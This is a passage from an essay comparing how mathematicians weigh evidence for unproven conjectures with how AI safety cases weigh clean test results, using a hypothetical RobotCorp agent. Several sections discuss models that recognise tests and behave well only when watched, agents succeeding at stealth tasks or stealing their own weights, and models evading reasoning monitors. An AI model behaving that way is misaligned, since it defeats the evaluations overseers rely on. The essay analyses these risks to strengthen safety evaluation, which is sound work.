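Here "efficiently computable" means that the time needed to compute each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. For example, suppose the market priced "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for every large n, and a trader sold one share in each of these statements. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, the trader would pay out $1 one time in ten and gain 20 cents a share on average. These profits would grow without limit, so a market that meets the criterion must bring the price down to about 10 cents.

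Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet the criterion. It combines all the efficient traders into one, giving less weight to those further down the list. On day n it sets prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true. The total gains never exceed $1 (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on), so none of these traders can exploit the market. In the long run the prices converge and obey the ordinary rules of probability. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that the method also gives sensible probabilities to statements that the axioms can neither prove nor refute.

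However, the criterion barely constrains prices on any particular day. Someone could replace the first million days of prices with arbitrary numbers and the market would still meet it, because no trader can make unlimited profits in a limited time. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it wastes computing power and may take extremely long to reach good prices. They open their paper by asking how much Yitang Zhang's theorem about gaps between primes should raise belief that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, but their method gives no usable answer. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues also acknowledge that how the algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent, which would be a serious drawback for anyone who had to review its conclusions.

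None of these accounts lets a safety reviewer calculate the probability of a leaf claim. Gowers's is probably the most useful, because it gives the reviewer two things to investigate: what would have to be true for the claim to be false despite the evidence, and how often that is the case.

### Whether anything short of proof justifies belief

Deductivists would reply that only proof justifies a mathematical belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, who wrote in 1884 that preferring proof to inductive evidence, whenever a proof is available, is part of the nature of mathematics. Frege's wording is milder than strict deductivism, since someone can prefer proof without thinking other evidence worthless.

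Strict deductivism fits badly with how mathematicians plan their work. In 1978 Daniel Gorenstein, who coordinated the classification of the finite simple groups, reported that it was nearly complete. He conceded that this might be meaningless, because "one does not speak of theorems as 'almost proved'", but estimated that more than 80% of the pages of the proof already existed. As Franklin points out, a deductivist would have to say that the finished steps gave no reason to expect the rest.

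Paseau argues that non-deductive justification is pervasive in mathematics. Most people who believe a theorem have never checked its proof and rely on experts who have. Proofs also start from axioms, and those of set theory are enough for almost all of mathematics. If these axioms contradicted one another, they would prove every statement, true or false. Kurt Gödel showed that set theory cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. A stronger theory could prove it, but that theory's consistency would also need support. Confidence that the axioms are consistent must therefore come from other evidence, such as the success of mathematics in science. This argument is strong because deductivists, who accept only proof as justification, need that confidence too.

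Paseau also makes the more radical claim that evidence short of proof can amount to knowledge. He reviews well-known definitions of knowledge and finds that none singles out proof. Some, such as true belief produced by a reliable process, allow knowledge of mathematics without proof. Others, such as the definition that requires a fact to cause the belief in it, do not apply to mathematics, since numbers do not cause anything. This is fairly weak support, because philosophers designed many of these definitions with everyday beliefs in mind and might well have left out a requirement of proof even if mathematical knowledge has one. Paseau agrees that the argument is not conclusive and cites an opposing paper by Marc Lange, who proposes a condition on knowledge that he thinks only proof can meet in mathematics.

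Paseau's discussion of lotteries is relevant to safety cases, although a safety case does not have to settle what counts as knowledge, since a company needs to know only whether the risk is low enough. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets has a 99.9999% chance of losing, but does not know that the ticket will lose. The holder would have exactly the same evidence if it were the winning ticket. In the best mathematical cases, by contrast, the evidence would probably have looked different if the conjecture were false.

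Some safety evidence resembles the odds on a lottery ticket, which are the same for the winning ticket as for any other. Suppose 999 of the last 1,000 AI agents that companies released had caused no serious harm. RobotCorp could cite this record for its own agent, but the record would be the same if its agent were the dangerous exception. The record helps set a prior. To improve on that prior, RobotCorp needs evidence that depends on the agent itself, such as a test that would probably have exposed a dangerous one.

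### Goodman's riddle and the wording of claims

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that agreement with past observations is not enough to make a generalisation believable. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green until a certain date, say the start of 2050, and blue afterwards. All observations of emeralds so far agree with "all emeralds are grue" as well as with "all emeralds are green", but nobody expects emeralds to turn blue in 2050.

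Gowers gives a mathematical version: no power of 2^1,000,000,000 is a sum of two primes, but every other even number above 2 is. Every check of Goldbach's conjecture so far also agrees with this altered conjecture. Both conjectures imply all the results, so the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1. If the altered conjecture was a billion times less likely than Goldbach's before the checks, it is still a billion times less likely after them.

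The evidence therefore doesn't favor either conjecture, so the choice between them depends on their priors. Gowers's no-miracle principle explains why these should differ. Goldbach's conjecture could be false only if something extraordinary happened among the primes. Otherwise, 2^1,000,000,000 would be a sum of two primes in a huge number of ways, which would make the altered conjecture false.

A large likelihood ratio can obscure the same difficulty. Franklin reports that Quentin Gronau and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers found the first 100 million digits of π to be 1.86 × 10³⁰ times more likely if the ten digits occur equally often in π than if they do not. But the ratio depends on the rival hypothesis. If the rival is that a bias begins only after the 200 millionth digit, the same evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1.

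How artificial a rule seems also depends on what people know. If points on a circle are placed so that no three of the lines joining them cross at one spot, then one, two, three, four and five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Doubling looks like the obvious rule, but a short argument shows that n points can never give more than n⁴ regions, a limit that repeated doubling eventually exceeds. The best remaining candidate is a more complicated formula, a polynomial, that would have looked contrived at the start. It predicts 31 regions for six points. Before this prediction is checked, Gowers gives the polynomial a 75% chance of being right, and supposes that 31 would turn up one time in six if the polynomial were wrong. Finding 31 regions then raises its probability to 18/19, or about 95%. The next prediction, 57 regions for seven points, is also correct and raises the probability to about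 99.5%.

A safety claim can become artificial when a company rewrites it to fit the results. Suppose RobotCorp's agent attempts 100 stealth tasks and succeeds at three, all of which involve backup logs. RobotCorp might then change Leaf D to say that the agent lacks the skill except with backup logs. The new claim fits all 100 results. But nobody had reason to expect this exception, and an agent with a general but unreliable skill at stealth might easily have produced the same results. To support the new claim, RobotCorp would need results from new tasks or an explanation of why backup logs are different.

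The hypothesis that a model behaves well in every test and dangerously in real use has the same form as "all emeralds are grue", where "grue" means green until 2050 and blue afterwards. People can dismiss the claim about emeralds because nothing would make them change colour in 2050. But a model that can recognise tests might well behave differently outside them, so reviewers cannot give this hypothesis a negligible prior. Good test results are equally likely under this hypothesis and the safety claim, so more of them will not help reviewers tell which is true. Reviewers would need evidence that is more likely under one hypothesis than the other, such as results from tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use.

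## Checked cases in mathematics and clean test runs in safety evaluation

The simplest non-deductive evidence for a general claim is a list of cases in which it held. A mathematician with a conjecture about whole numbers can have a computer test it on one number after another. Testers of an AI system give it one task after another and note whether it does anything harmful. Mathematicians have learned to be wary of judging such evidence by the length of the list, because some conjectures passed every early check and still turned out to be false.

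### The evidence for Goldbach's conjecture

In *Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture and computation of prime gaps*, Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi (2014) report confirming the conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. For each number, their program found the smallest prime that can be added to another prime to make that number. For 98 this is 19, because 98 − 19 = 79 is prime and subtracting any smaller prime from 98 does not leave a prime. The project's website, *Goldbach conjecture verification*, reports that the work took the equivalent of about 782 years on a single processor core, including a second check of the first tenth of the range.

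No number in the range needed a smallest prime above 9,781, and the one that needed 9,781 is larger than 3 × 10¹⁸. Even for that number, the search found a pair within the first 1,200 or so primes, with tens of quadrillions still to try. This is more informative than a bare pass because it shows that no number came anywhere near failing.

Goldbach's conjecture was still open in September 2026, when the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had proved a weaker statement: every even number above 2 is a sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors.

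The long list of checked numbers probably explains little of mathematicians' confidence in Goldbach's conjecture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the checks had reached about 10,000 by 1885 and 100,000 by 1938. But G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood had already written in 1922 that there was "no reasonable doubt" that the conjecture was correct. Computers have since extended the range more than a trillionfold, but there was little doubt even before then.

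In 2007 the philosopher Alan Baker argued that such a list should not raise confidence at all. Baker's *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024) restates the argument before rejecting it. Numbers of different sizes have different properties. Squares and primes, for instance, become rarer as numbers get larger. People can only check numbers that they can write down, which Baker called "minute". His limit is generous enough that 10⁸⁰⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, counts as minute. Nobody will ever check the infinitely many numbers above the limit, so any sample is a vanishingly small share of all numbers and comes entirely from the small end.

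Gowers replies that this objection has force only if there is a reason to suspect that small numbers are unrepresentative, and whether there is one depends on the problem. If some simple quantity for networks of n points had a maximum of n − 1 for every n up to 10, he might find those ten cases very convincing, because a more complicated rule would almost certainly have given a different value by then. He would want many more cases for a problem about primes, where some phenomena appear only among very large numbers.

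For Goldbach's conjecture, small numbers do seem to be unrepresentative, but in a way that strengthens the evidence. In 1894 Georg Cantor published a table showing how many ways each even number up to 1,000 can be written as a sum of two primes. The count goes up and down but tends to grow. The number 10 has two ways (3 + 7 and 5 + 5), whereas every even number around 100,000 has at least 500. Since the conjecture fails only if the count drops to zero, it was most likely to fail among the small numbers. Paseau compares the conjecture to a climber who has passed the steepest part of a mountain face. The growth of the count is itself a pattern in checked cases, but heuristic arguments about the primes also predict it.

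Baker's new view extends this to conjectures in general. He still thinks that samples of small numbers are biased, but now believes that the bias makes them a harder test. Someone testing a supposed limit on human endurance would do better to measure 1,000 professional athletes than 1,000 random people, because an athlete is more likely to exceed it. The first 1,000 numbers are similarly rich in unusual cases, so a rule that fails for numbers with some special property is likely to fail early. These cases include 2, the only even prime and the one even number that Goldbach's conjecture has to exclude, and 144, the largest square in the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, where each term is the sum of the previous two).

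Paseau also gives an argument that applies to any conjecture. If every additional case adds at least a little confidence, and confidence can never exceed 100%, the additions must eventually become negligible. Nearly all the support that checking can provide must then come from some initial stretch of numbers. The argument is valid, but it doesn't establish how long that stretch is, and for some conjectures the stretch may extend far beyond what any computer could check.

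### Conjectures that failed late

Baker's opening example is a false conjecture that holds for small numbers. In 1919 George Pólya sorted whole numbers by whether they have an odd or even number of prime factors, counting repeated factors, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. At every point up to 1,500, at least half of the numbers so far had an odd number of factors, and Pólya conjectured that this would always be true. *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture* (2011) recounts that Haselgrove announced a disproof in 1958, and that Tanaka later found the first failure at 906,150,257. That is about 600,000 times as far as Pólya had checked.

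Haselgrove's result did not greatly surprise specialists. Ingham had already shown that Pólya's conjecture, if true, would impose a very restrictive condition on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. This theoretical reason for doubt proved a better guide than the 1,500 cases that supported the conjecture.

The Mertens conjecture, from 1897, concerns a similar count, which leaves out numbers divisible by the square of a prime. M(x) is the difference between how many of the remaining numbers up to x have an even number of prime factors and how many have an odd number. The conjecture is that the size of M(x) never exceeds √x. Von Sterneck, who computed M(x) for selected x up to 5 million, proposed a limit half as large for every x above 200. *Practical Computations of the Mertens Function* (2026) reports Neubauer's 1963 finding that this stricter limit fails near 7.76 billion.

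Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the Mertens conjecture in 1985 by an indirect method that did not produce a counterexample, and nobody has found one since. *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture* (2016) reports values of M(x) for every x up to 10¹⁶, and *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025) notes that over almost this entire range M(x) stays within 0.571√x, well inside the conjectured bound of √x. The 2016 paper also proves that M(x) eventually rises above 1.82√x and falls below −1.83√x, although the computed values alone would suggest that the conjecture is true.

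The first counterexample may be extremely large. *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture* (2025) shows that one exists below about exp(1.96 × 10¹⁹), a number with some 8.5 quintillion digits. Kotnik and van de Lune, specialists who knew the Mertens conjecture was false, had conjectured that the first counterexample would be near exp(5.15 × 10²³), which the new limit rules out.

A third example involves Li(x), the integral of 1/ln t from 2 to x, which estimates the number of primes up to x. Li(x) was larger than the true number in every case anyone had checked, but Littlewood proved that the order must eventually reverse. Upper bounds on the first reversal are known as Skewes's numbers. In 2007, Baker used one of them, which is so large that it takes a tower of exponents to write, as his only example of a pattern that might hold for all minute numbers and then fail. Paseau (2021), in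 *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, gives a much lower bound of about 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. That number is minute by Baker's definition, so the pattern no longer works as his example, although no computer will ever check every case up to that bound.

All of these conjectures concern running totals. They fail only when many small fluctuations happen to push the total in the same direction, which may not occur until the numbers are extremely large. Baker's argument for trusting small numbers works better for conjectures that would fail at a single peculiar number. It gives little reason to trust a running total that has fit the conjecture so far.

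The number e^(π√163) shows that a pattern can also end abruptly. Its first twelve decimal places are all 9s, and anyone who stopped there might well conclude that it is an integer. Gowers explains that it equals a series that begins with 640,320³ + 744 and continues with extremely small terms, which accounts for both the 9s and their end. He finds it much harder to imagine a pattern that starts only after a very long stretch without one. The 62.8 trillion digits of π computed so far show no sign of a pattern, and he therefore takes them as good evidence that every digit occurs equally often. A bias would need a reason, and almost all the reasons he can think of would make it obvious within the first million digits.

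### How experts read the evidence for the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis has one of the longest lists of checked cases in mathematics. It states that the zeros of the zeta function, apart from an easily described set, all lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane. Platt and Trudgian (2020) confirmed this for the lowest 12,363,153,437,138 zeros in *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3·10¹²*. They used interval arithmetic, which bounds the rounding error at every step. A calculation from 2004 had reached almost as high, but it was unclear how it prevented rounding errors from building up. The strength of evidence from checked cases therefore depends on how reliably the procedure decides whether each case passed.

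Experts disagreed about how much such calculations proved. Any zero off the line was expected to occur near an unusually high peak of the function, and such peaks are rare. Odlyzko therefore searched where a counterexample seemed more likely. He calculated 175 million consecutive zeros at a height of around 10²⁰ and found every one on the line. Enrico Bombieri, who wrote the official description of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize, cited this as evidence for the hypothesis. Odlyzko remained agnostic. He wrote that "the zeta function reaches its asymptotic behavior slowly", meaning that even zeros at that height may not resemble those much higher up. He and Bombieri had the same data but disagreed about whether a counterexample would have appeared by that height.

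### When a clean run counts

Bayes' rule makes this disagreement precise. Let d be the probability that a failure, if the claim is false, would have shown up in the range checked. A true claim guarantees a clean run, and a false one allows it with probability 1 − d, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the claim is

**1 / (1 − d)**

A clean run doubles the odds that a claim is true if the run had a 50% chance of exposing a failure were the claim false. It multiplies the odds by 10 if that chance was 90%, and by 100 if it was 99%. The number of cases matters only because it affects that chance. Clean results on ten small networks can be better evidence than ten trillion checked zeros of the Riemann zeta function, if a failure would almost certainly have shown up in one of the ten networks.

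The conjecture that all perfect numbers are even has the opposite problem. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, for example 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Ochem and Rao proved in 2012 that an odd one would have to exceed 10¹⁵⁰⁰, as Paseau points out. So d is now zero for any search among smaller numbers, and finding no odd perfect number there adds no evidence for the conjecture.

Mathematicians have to estimate d from what they know about how a conjecture could fail, and they may be wrong, as Kotnik and van de Lune were about the Mertens conjecture. Software testers have an important advantage because they can often choose their cases at random.

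Paseau illustrates the advantage of random sampling with a thought experiment. One person knows only that Goldbach's conjecture holds for the even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Another has never seen a proof that sin²θ + cos²θ = 1 but has confirmed the identity for 4 × 10¹⁸ angles drawn at random from the full circle. Paseau expects most people to find the second person's evidence stronger, because it comes from the whole range and not just from one end.

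### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses, and testers run n independent tests drawn at random from those uses. Each test is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and d is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rate that would have shown up with 95% probability, the testers set the chance of a clean run to 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

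**p ≈ 3 / n**

If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 10,000 tests, the limit is about 3 in 10,000. The result is therefore compatible with 300 failures in a million uses, and a popular AI product can reach a million uses within a day.

The 95% describes the testing procedure. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, at least 95% of such test programmes would produce at least one failure. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n, which would also depend on the prior.

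In the RobotCorp example, the rule is useful for Leaf B, the claim that reviewers and checking tools catch nearly all harmful changes. If they caught all of 300 planted changes, the company could set an upper limit of about 1% on the share they miss, provided the planted changes resembled those the agent might make. The rule is almost useless for the top claim, that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. To support that claim by experience alone, RobotCorp would need 30,000 three-month periods without harm, or 7,500 years.

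### Even odds of another clean run

A Bayesian calculation gives a similarly modest result. Suppose the testers start with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Before any testing, the probability of n clean tests is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all these rates:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 1)

By the same formula, the probability of 2n clean tests is 1/(2n + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that another n tests will be clean, given that the first n were:

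**P(n more clean | n clean) = (n + 1) / (2n + 1) ≈ 1/2**

After n clean tests, the chance that the next use will also be clean is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 99.99% when n is 10,000. But the chance that the next 10,000 uses will all be clean is barely above 50%. A company can therefore be right to feel almost sure of its system at each use, and still have only even odds of getting through as many uses as it ran tests without a failure.

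The choice of prior has a large effect. A uniform prior gives no weight to the possibility that the system never fails. If the testers instead give that possibility a 50% chance, and spread the other 50% evenly over all failure rates, then 10,000 clean tests raise the chance of a perfect system to 99.99%. Most of this increase comes from the assumption about faulty systems. Under an even spread, half of them would fail more than half the time, and testing easily exposes systems that bad. A system that fails once in a million uses would pass all 10,000 tests 99% of the time, so if that is the alternative, the clean tests favor a perfect system by a likelihood ratio of only 1.01.

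Mathematicians can reasonably give a substantial prior to an exact rule, because patterns in numbers often hold exactly, for reasons that someone later discovers. It is harder to see why a large neural network trained on examples would have a failure rate of exactly zero. The realistic hypotheses about such a network differ in how rare its failures are, and n clean tests do little to distinguish between failure rates that are all far below 1/n.

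### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A common target for an aircraft's most critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this requires 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take more than 340,000 years with one machine and 34 years with 10,000 machines running simultaneously.

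Two papers from 1993 worked out the consequences for software. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini derived the even-odds result and asked whether other evidence could make up for the limits of testing. They considered the record of faults found and repaired during development, models of how a system's parts combine, and good engineering practice. Combining these sources lets engineers justify somewhat higher reliability than testing alone, but Littlewood and Strigini thought it was not nearly enough. They concluded that no method then existed for showing that a system dependent on complex software had reached ultrahigh dependability. A particular system might still be that reliable without anyone being able to show it.

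Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion and also objected to a popular remedy, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions outvote one that fails. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million uses. But teams may make the same mistake on the same difficult input. If a shared mistake affects one use in 100,000, the joint failure rate is about 1,000 times higher than that. To confirm independence by testing, engineers would have to measure how often the versions fail together, which takes as long as the direct reliability test they wanted to avoid. A developer who multiplies the failure rates of a human reviewer and an automated monitor also assumes that their failures are independent.

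AI safety cases usually set targets for a whole period of use, so a target less demanding than one in a billion can still require a failure rate that low per task. If RobotCorp's agent carried out 100,000 tasks in three months, a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm over the period would mean a failure rate of about one in a billion per task. Severe harm usually takes more than one bad action, so the safety case need not rest entirely on tests of individual tasks. Some researchers also try to estimate the probability of failures too rare to sample, without waiting for one to occur.

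### Where AI tests depart from random sampling

The rule of three holds only if the tests are independent of one another and come from the same mix of situations as real use. Both conditions are hard to meet with AI systems.

Test suites often contain many variations on relatively few scenarios. Suppose RobotCorp generates 10,000 tests by changing the names and file contents in 50 basic scenarios. If the agent's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, the company has effectively run about 50 tests, and its upper limit on the failure rate is about 6%, not 0.03%. If it reports only the 10,000 tests, it makes the evidence look 200 times stronger than it is.

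Conditions of use also change. Suppose the agent fails once in every 200 tasks that involve backup logs and never on anything else. If such tasks make up 1% of the tests, 10,000 tests will include 100 of them and have about a 60% chance of finding no failures. If they find none, RobotCorp would report an upper limit of 300 failures in a million uses, well above the true figure of 50. But if people find the agent so useful with backup logs that these tasks become a fifth of its work, it will fail 1,000 times in a million uses, even though the agent hasn't changed and the test results are still accurate. An agent with a good record is especially likely to meet new conditions, because people give it more permissions and harder work.

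Random sampling provides even weaker evidence of safety when users look for failures. Suppose one request in 10 million, worded in an unusual way, gets a model to give dangerous instructions. Ten thousand random tests would almost certainly miss it. But someone who wants the instructions can try thousands of wordings, learn from partial successes and publish the one that works. After that, how rarely ordinary requests trigger the failure no longer matters. Developers therefore also employ red teams, people who attack a system before release.

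The counterexamples to Pólya's conjecture are fixed numbers, and no amount of searching could change them. But a user with a bad motive can deliberately trigger an AI system's rare failures, and so could a badly motivated system. In such cases testers have no sampling formula for d, so they have to estimate it from the skill and effort of the people who searched for failures.

### Tests that the model recognises

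Random sampling also relies on a system behaving the same way under test as in use. This holds for a calculator but might not for a model that can tell when it is being tested.

Suppose a model recognises some share of the tests and, in the worst case, always behaves well on those. Only the remaining tests can reveal a failure, so only those count in the rule of three. The table applies this calculation to 10,000 clean tests.

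| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that could reveal a failure | Failures in a million uses still compatible with the results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 300 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 600 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 30,000 |
| All | 0 | No limit |

Even these figures may be too favourable, because they assume that the unrecognised tests are a fair sample of real use. Tests for the most serious harms are often the easiest to recognise. A scenario in which an agent finds an unguarded copy of its own weights and a reason to steal them looks more contrived than a request to fix a program. The unrecognised 10% may therefore consist almost entirely of routine tasks, on which even a dangerous model would behave well.

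To use such a table, a developer needs to know how often its model recognises tests. One method is to count how often the model's written reasoning mentions that a situation looks like a test. Another is to ask the model to sort a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. Neither method measures this rate exactly, because a model may recognise a test without writing this down, and a model that can sort transcripts when asked may not consider during a task whether it is being tested.

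Recent reports suggest that the problem is growing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report released with the model in November 2026, recorded more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. The card also found that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, as Zvi Mowshowitz relates in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that such models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Counts of remarks about being tested are therefore best treated as minimums. If the count falls from one model to the next, the newer model may recognise fewer tests or may just mention it less often.

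A model can know that it is being tested and still behave as it would in real use. Researchers can check whether this knowledge changes its behaviour by making the same task more or less realistic, or by altering the internal activity that seems to represent the thought of being tested, and seeing whether the model misbehaves more often. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of tasks when this activity is suppressed and in none when it is left alone. Its clean record would then be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. If the rate stayed at zero either way, the record would deserve more weight, but only to the extent that the researchers had grounds for believing they had suppressed the right activity. They could first test the method on a model organism trained to behave badly whenever it believes nobody is testing it. If suppression did not bring out the bad behaviour there, finding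 none in the real agent would be very weak evidence that the agent behaves well when it is not being tested.

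## Arguments that treat unknown quantities as if they were random

Much of the confidence in Goldbach's conjecture comes from a heuristic argument that treats the primes as if they were scattered at random. AI researchers hope to use similar arguments to estimate how often an AI system will do something too rare to show up in tests.

### The random model of the primes

Among whole numbers near n, about one in every ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a billion, for example, ln n is 20.7, so roughly one number in 21 is prime. In the 1930s the mathematician Harald Cramér used this fact to model the primes as a random set that contains each number n with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. If a statement is almost certain to hold for such a random set, it is probably true of the primes.

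We can use the model to estimate the number of twin primes, meaning primes x for which x + 2 is also prime. If whether x is prime is independent of whether x + 2 is prime, both are prime with probability 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x below a billion gives about 2.59 million pairs, which is much lower than the true count of 3,424,506.

The error comes from small divisors. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers that chance. For neither x nor x + 2 to be a multiple of 3, x must leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, which is true of a third of all x. If the two were independent, the proportion would be 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. Each prime requires a similar correction.

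| Divisor | Share of x for which it divides neither x nor x + 2 | Share if the two were independent | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 16/25 | 15/16 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 36/49 | 35/36 |

The corrections for larger primes get closer and closer to 1, and the product of all the corrections is about 1.32. The corrected estimate is 3,425,308 pairs, which differs from the true count by about one part in 4,000.

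### What the model implies for Goldbach's conjecture

For an even number n, the model's expected number of prime pairs that add up to n is roughly

**n / (2 (ln n)²)**

An even number n can be split into two numbers in about n/2 ways, and the probability that both are prime is about 1/(ln n)². Near 4 × 10¹⁸, where computer checks of Goldbach's conjecture stopped, ln n is 42.8, so multiplying the two gives about 10¹⁵ prime pairs on average. If many independent trials produce m successes on average, the probability of none is about e⁻ᵐ. The chance that an even number of this size has no prime pair is therefore about exp(−10¹⁵), a decimal with more than 400 trillion zeros after the point.

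There are infinitely many larger even numbers, but their chances of failure shrink quickly because the expected number of pairs keeps growing. These chances add up to only about 2,000 times the first one, and that total is still negligible. The formula gives much higher chances of having no pair for small numbers, such as 9% for 100 and about 1 in 36,000 for 1,000. Checking the first few thousand numbers therefore removed nearly all of the risk under the model.

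The figure exp(−10¹⁵) should not be read as the probability that Goldbach's conjecture is false. Without corrections for small divisors, the same calculation predicts that each odd number near 4 × 10¹⁸ is the sum of two primes in about 10¹⁵ ways. An odd number has at most one such pair, because one of the primes must be 2, and most odd numbers have none. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, distinguish two reasons why such an estimate can be wrong. One is chance, which the calculation covers. The other is that someone may later notice a connection between events the calculation treated as independent, which it does not quantify. Even a one in a million chance that the primes have some hidden structure that matters here is far larger than exp(−10¹⁵).

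The argument therefore gets its weight from the accuracy of the model's other predictions, such as the twin prime count. The corrected model also predicts that multiples of 3 have about twice as many Goldbach pairs as other even numbers of similar size. If n is a multiple of 3 and p is a prime other than 3, then n − p is never a multiple of 3, whereas for other n it is a multiple of 3 for about half of the primes, which rules those primes out. For example, 90 has nine pairs, while 88 and 92 have four each. Hidden structure that left some large even number without any pairs would probably disturb counts like these too. It might not if it affected only a few numbers, but according to Gowers even such a coincidence would need a reason.

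### Where random models break

In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that Cramér's model is wrong about short stretches of numbers. If x has 435 digits and ln x is about 1,000, a stretch of (ln x)³ numbers near x, or a billion, should contain about a million primes. In Cramér's model, chance would seldom change this count by more than a few thousand, and the percentage error would shrink towards zero as x grew. Maier showed that however large x becomes, some stretches of length (ln x)³ have too many primes by a fixed percentage and others have too few.

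Small divisors are again the cause. Maier looked at stretches of numbers that start just after a number divisible by every small prime, where the multiples of those primes fall in an unusual pattern. His result probably does not weaken the argument for Goldbach's conjecture, because the pairs that sum to n are spread over the whole range up to n, and local irregularities should largely average out. Christiano and colleagues note that mathematicians generally trust Cramér's model only for "global" questions of this kind, but decide informally which questions qualify.

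Algebra can make the presumption of independence fail more thoroughly. Fermat's equation for cubes, a³ + b³ = c³, has no solution in positive integers, but the presumption predicts one. If b is no larger than a, the sum on the left lies between a³ and 2a³. For each a, there are a possible values of b, and about 0.26a cubes in this range. If the sums and the cubes were scattered independently among the a³ numbers in the range, the expected number of matches would be a × 0.26a / a³, or 0.26/a. The sum of this over all a grows slowly but without limit, so a solution should exist with probability 1.

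In fact there are no solutions. Christiano and colleagues calculate that about three should have turned up with a below a million, and that finding none would happen by luck about 5% of the time. The real explanation is a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. Analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all. Taking this into account lowers the estimated probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

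Such reversals seem to be uncommon. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers, but the same type of estimate predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread. In 1988 Noam Elkies showed that the estimate was right and the conjecture false. The smallest solution is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

### Heuristic estimators

Christiano and colleagues wrote their paper at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety. They want to make this reasoning precise enough for a computer to check. They estimated, from a sample of the 105 Wikipedia pages on unsolved problems in number theory, that they could find a convincing argument of this sort for more than 75% of the conjectures. They caution that the estimate rests on their own judgement and that they had no formal test for a bad argument.

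A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. A heuristic estimator would take a formally defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and would always return a numerical best estimate based on them. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. With no information about the digits, the estimate should be 20 × 4.5, or 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 should raise it to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 should return it to 90. Once all twenty digits are known, the estimate is the exact answer, 78.

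The presumption of independence means treating two quantities as independent by default when nobody has said how they are related. Suppose a program raises an alarm only when 20 internal switches are all on, and each is on for half of all inputs. A reasonable first estimate is that 1/2²⁰ of inputs, or about one in a million, raise the alarm. If somebody then proves that two of the switches almost always agree, the estimate should double to about one in 500,000.

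Christiano and colleagues list six conditions that a good estimator should meet:

1. The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
2. The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
3. Anyone who can prove that X is at least zero can turn the proof into an argument that keeps the estimate from being negative.
4. Irrelevant arguments do not change the estimate.
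5. Repeating or reordering the arguments does not change it either.
6. If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

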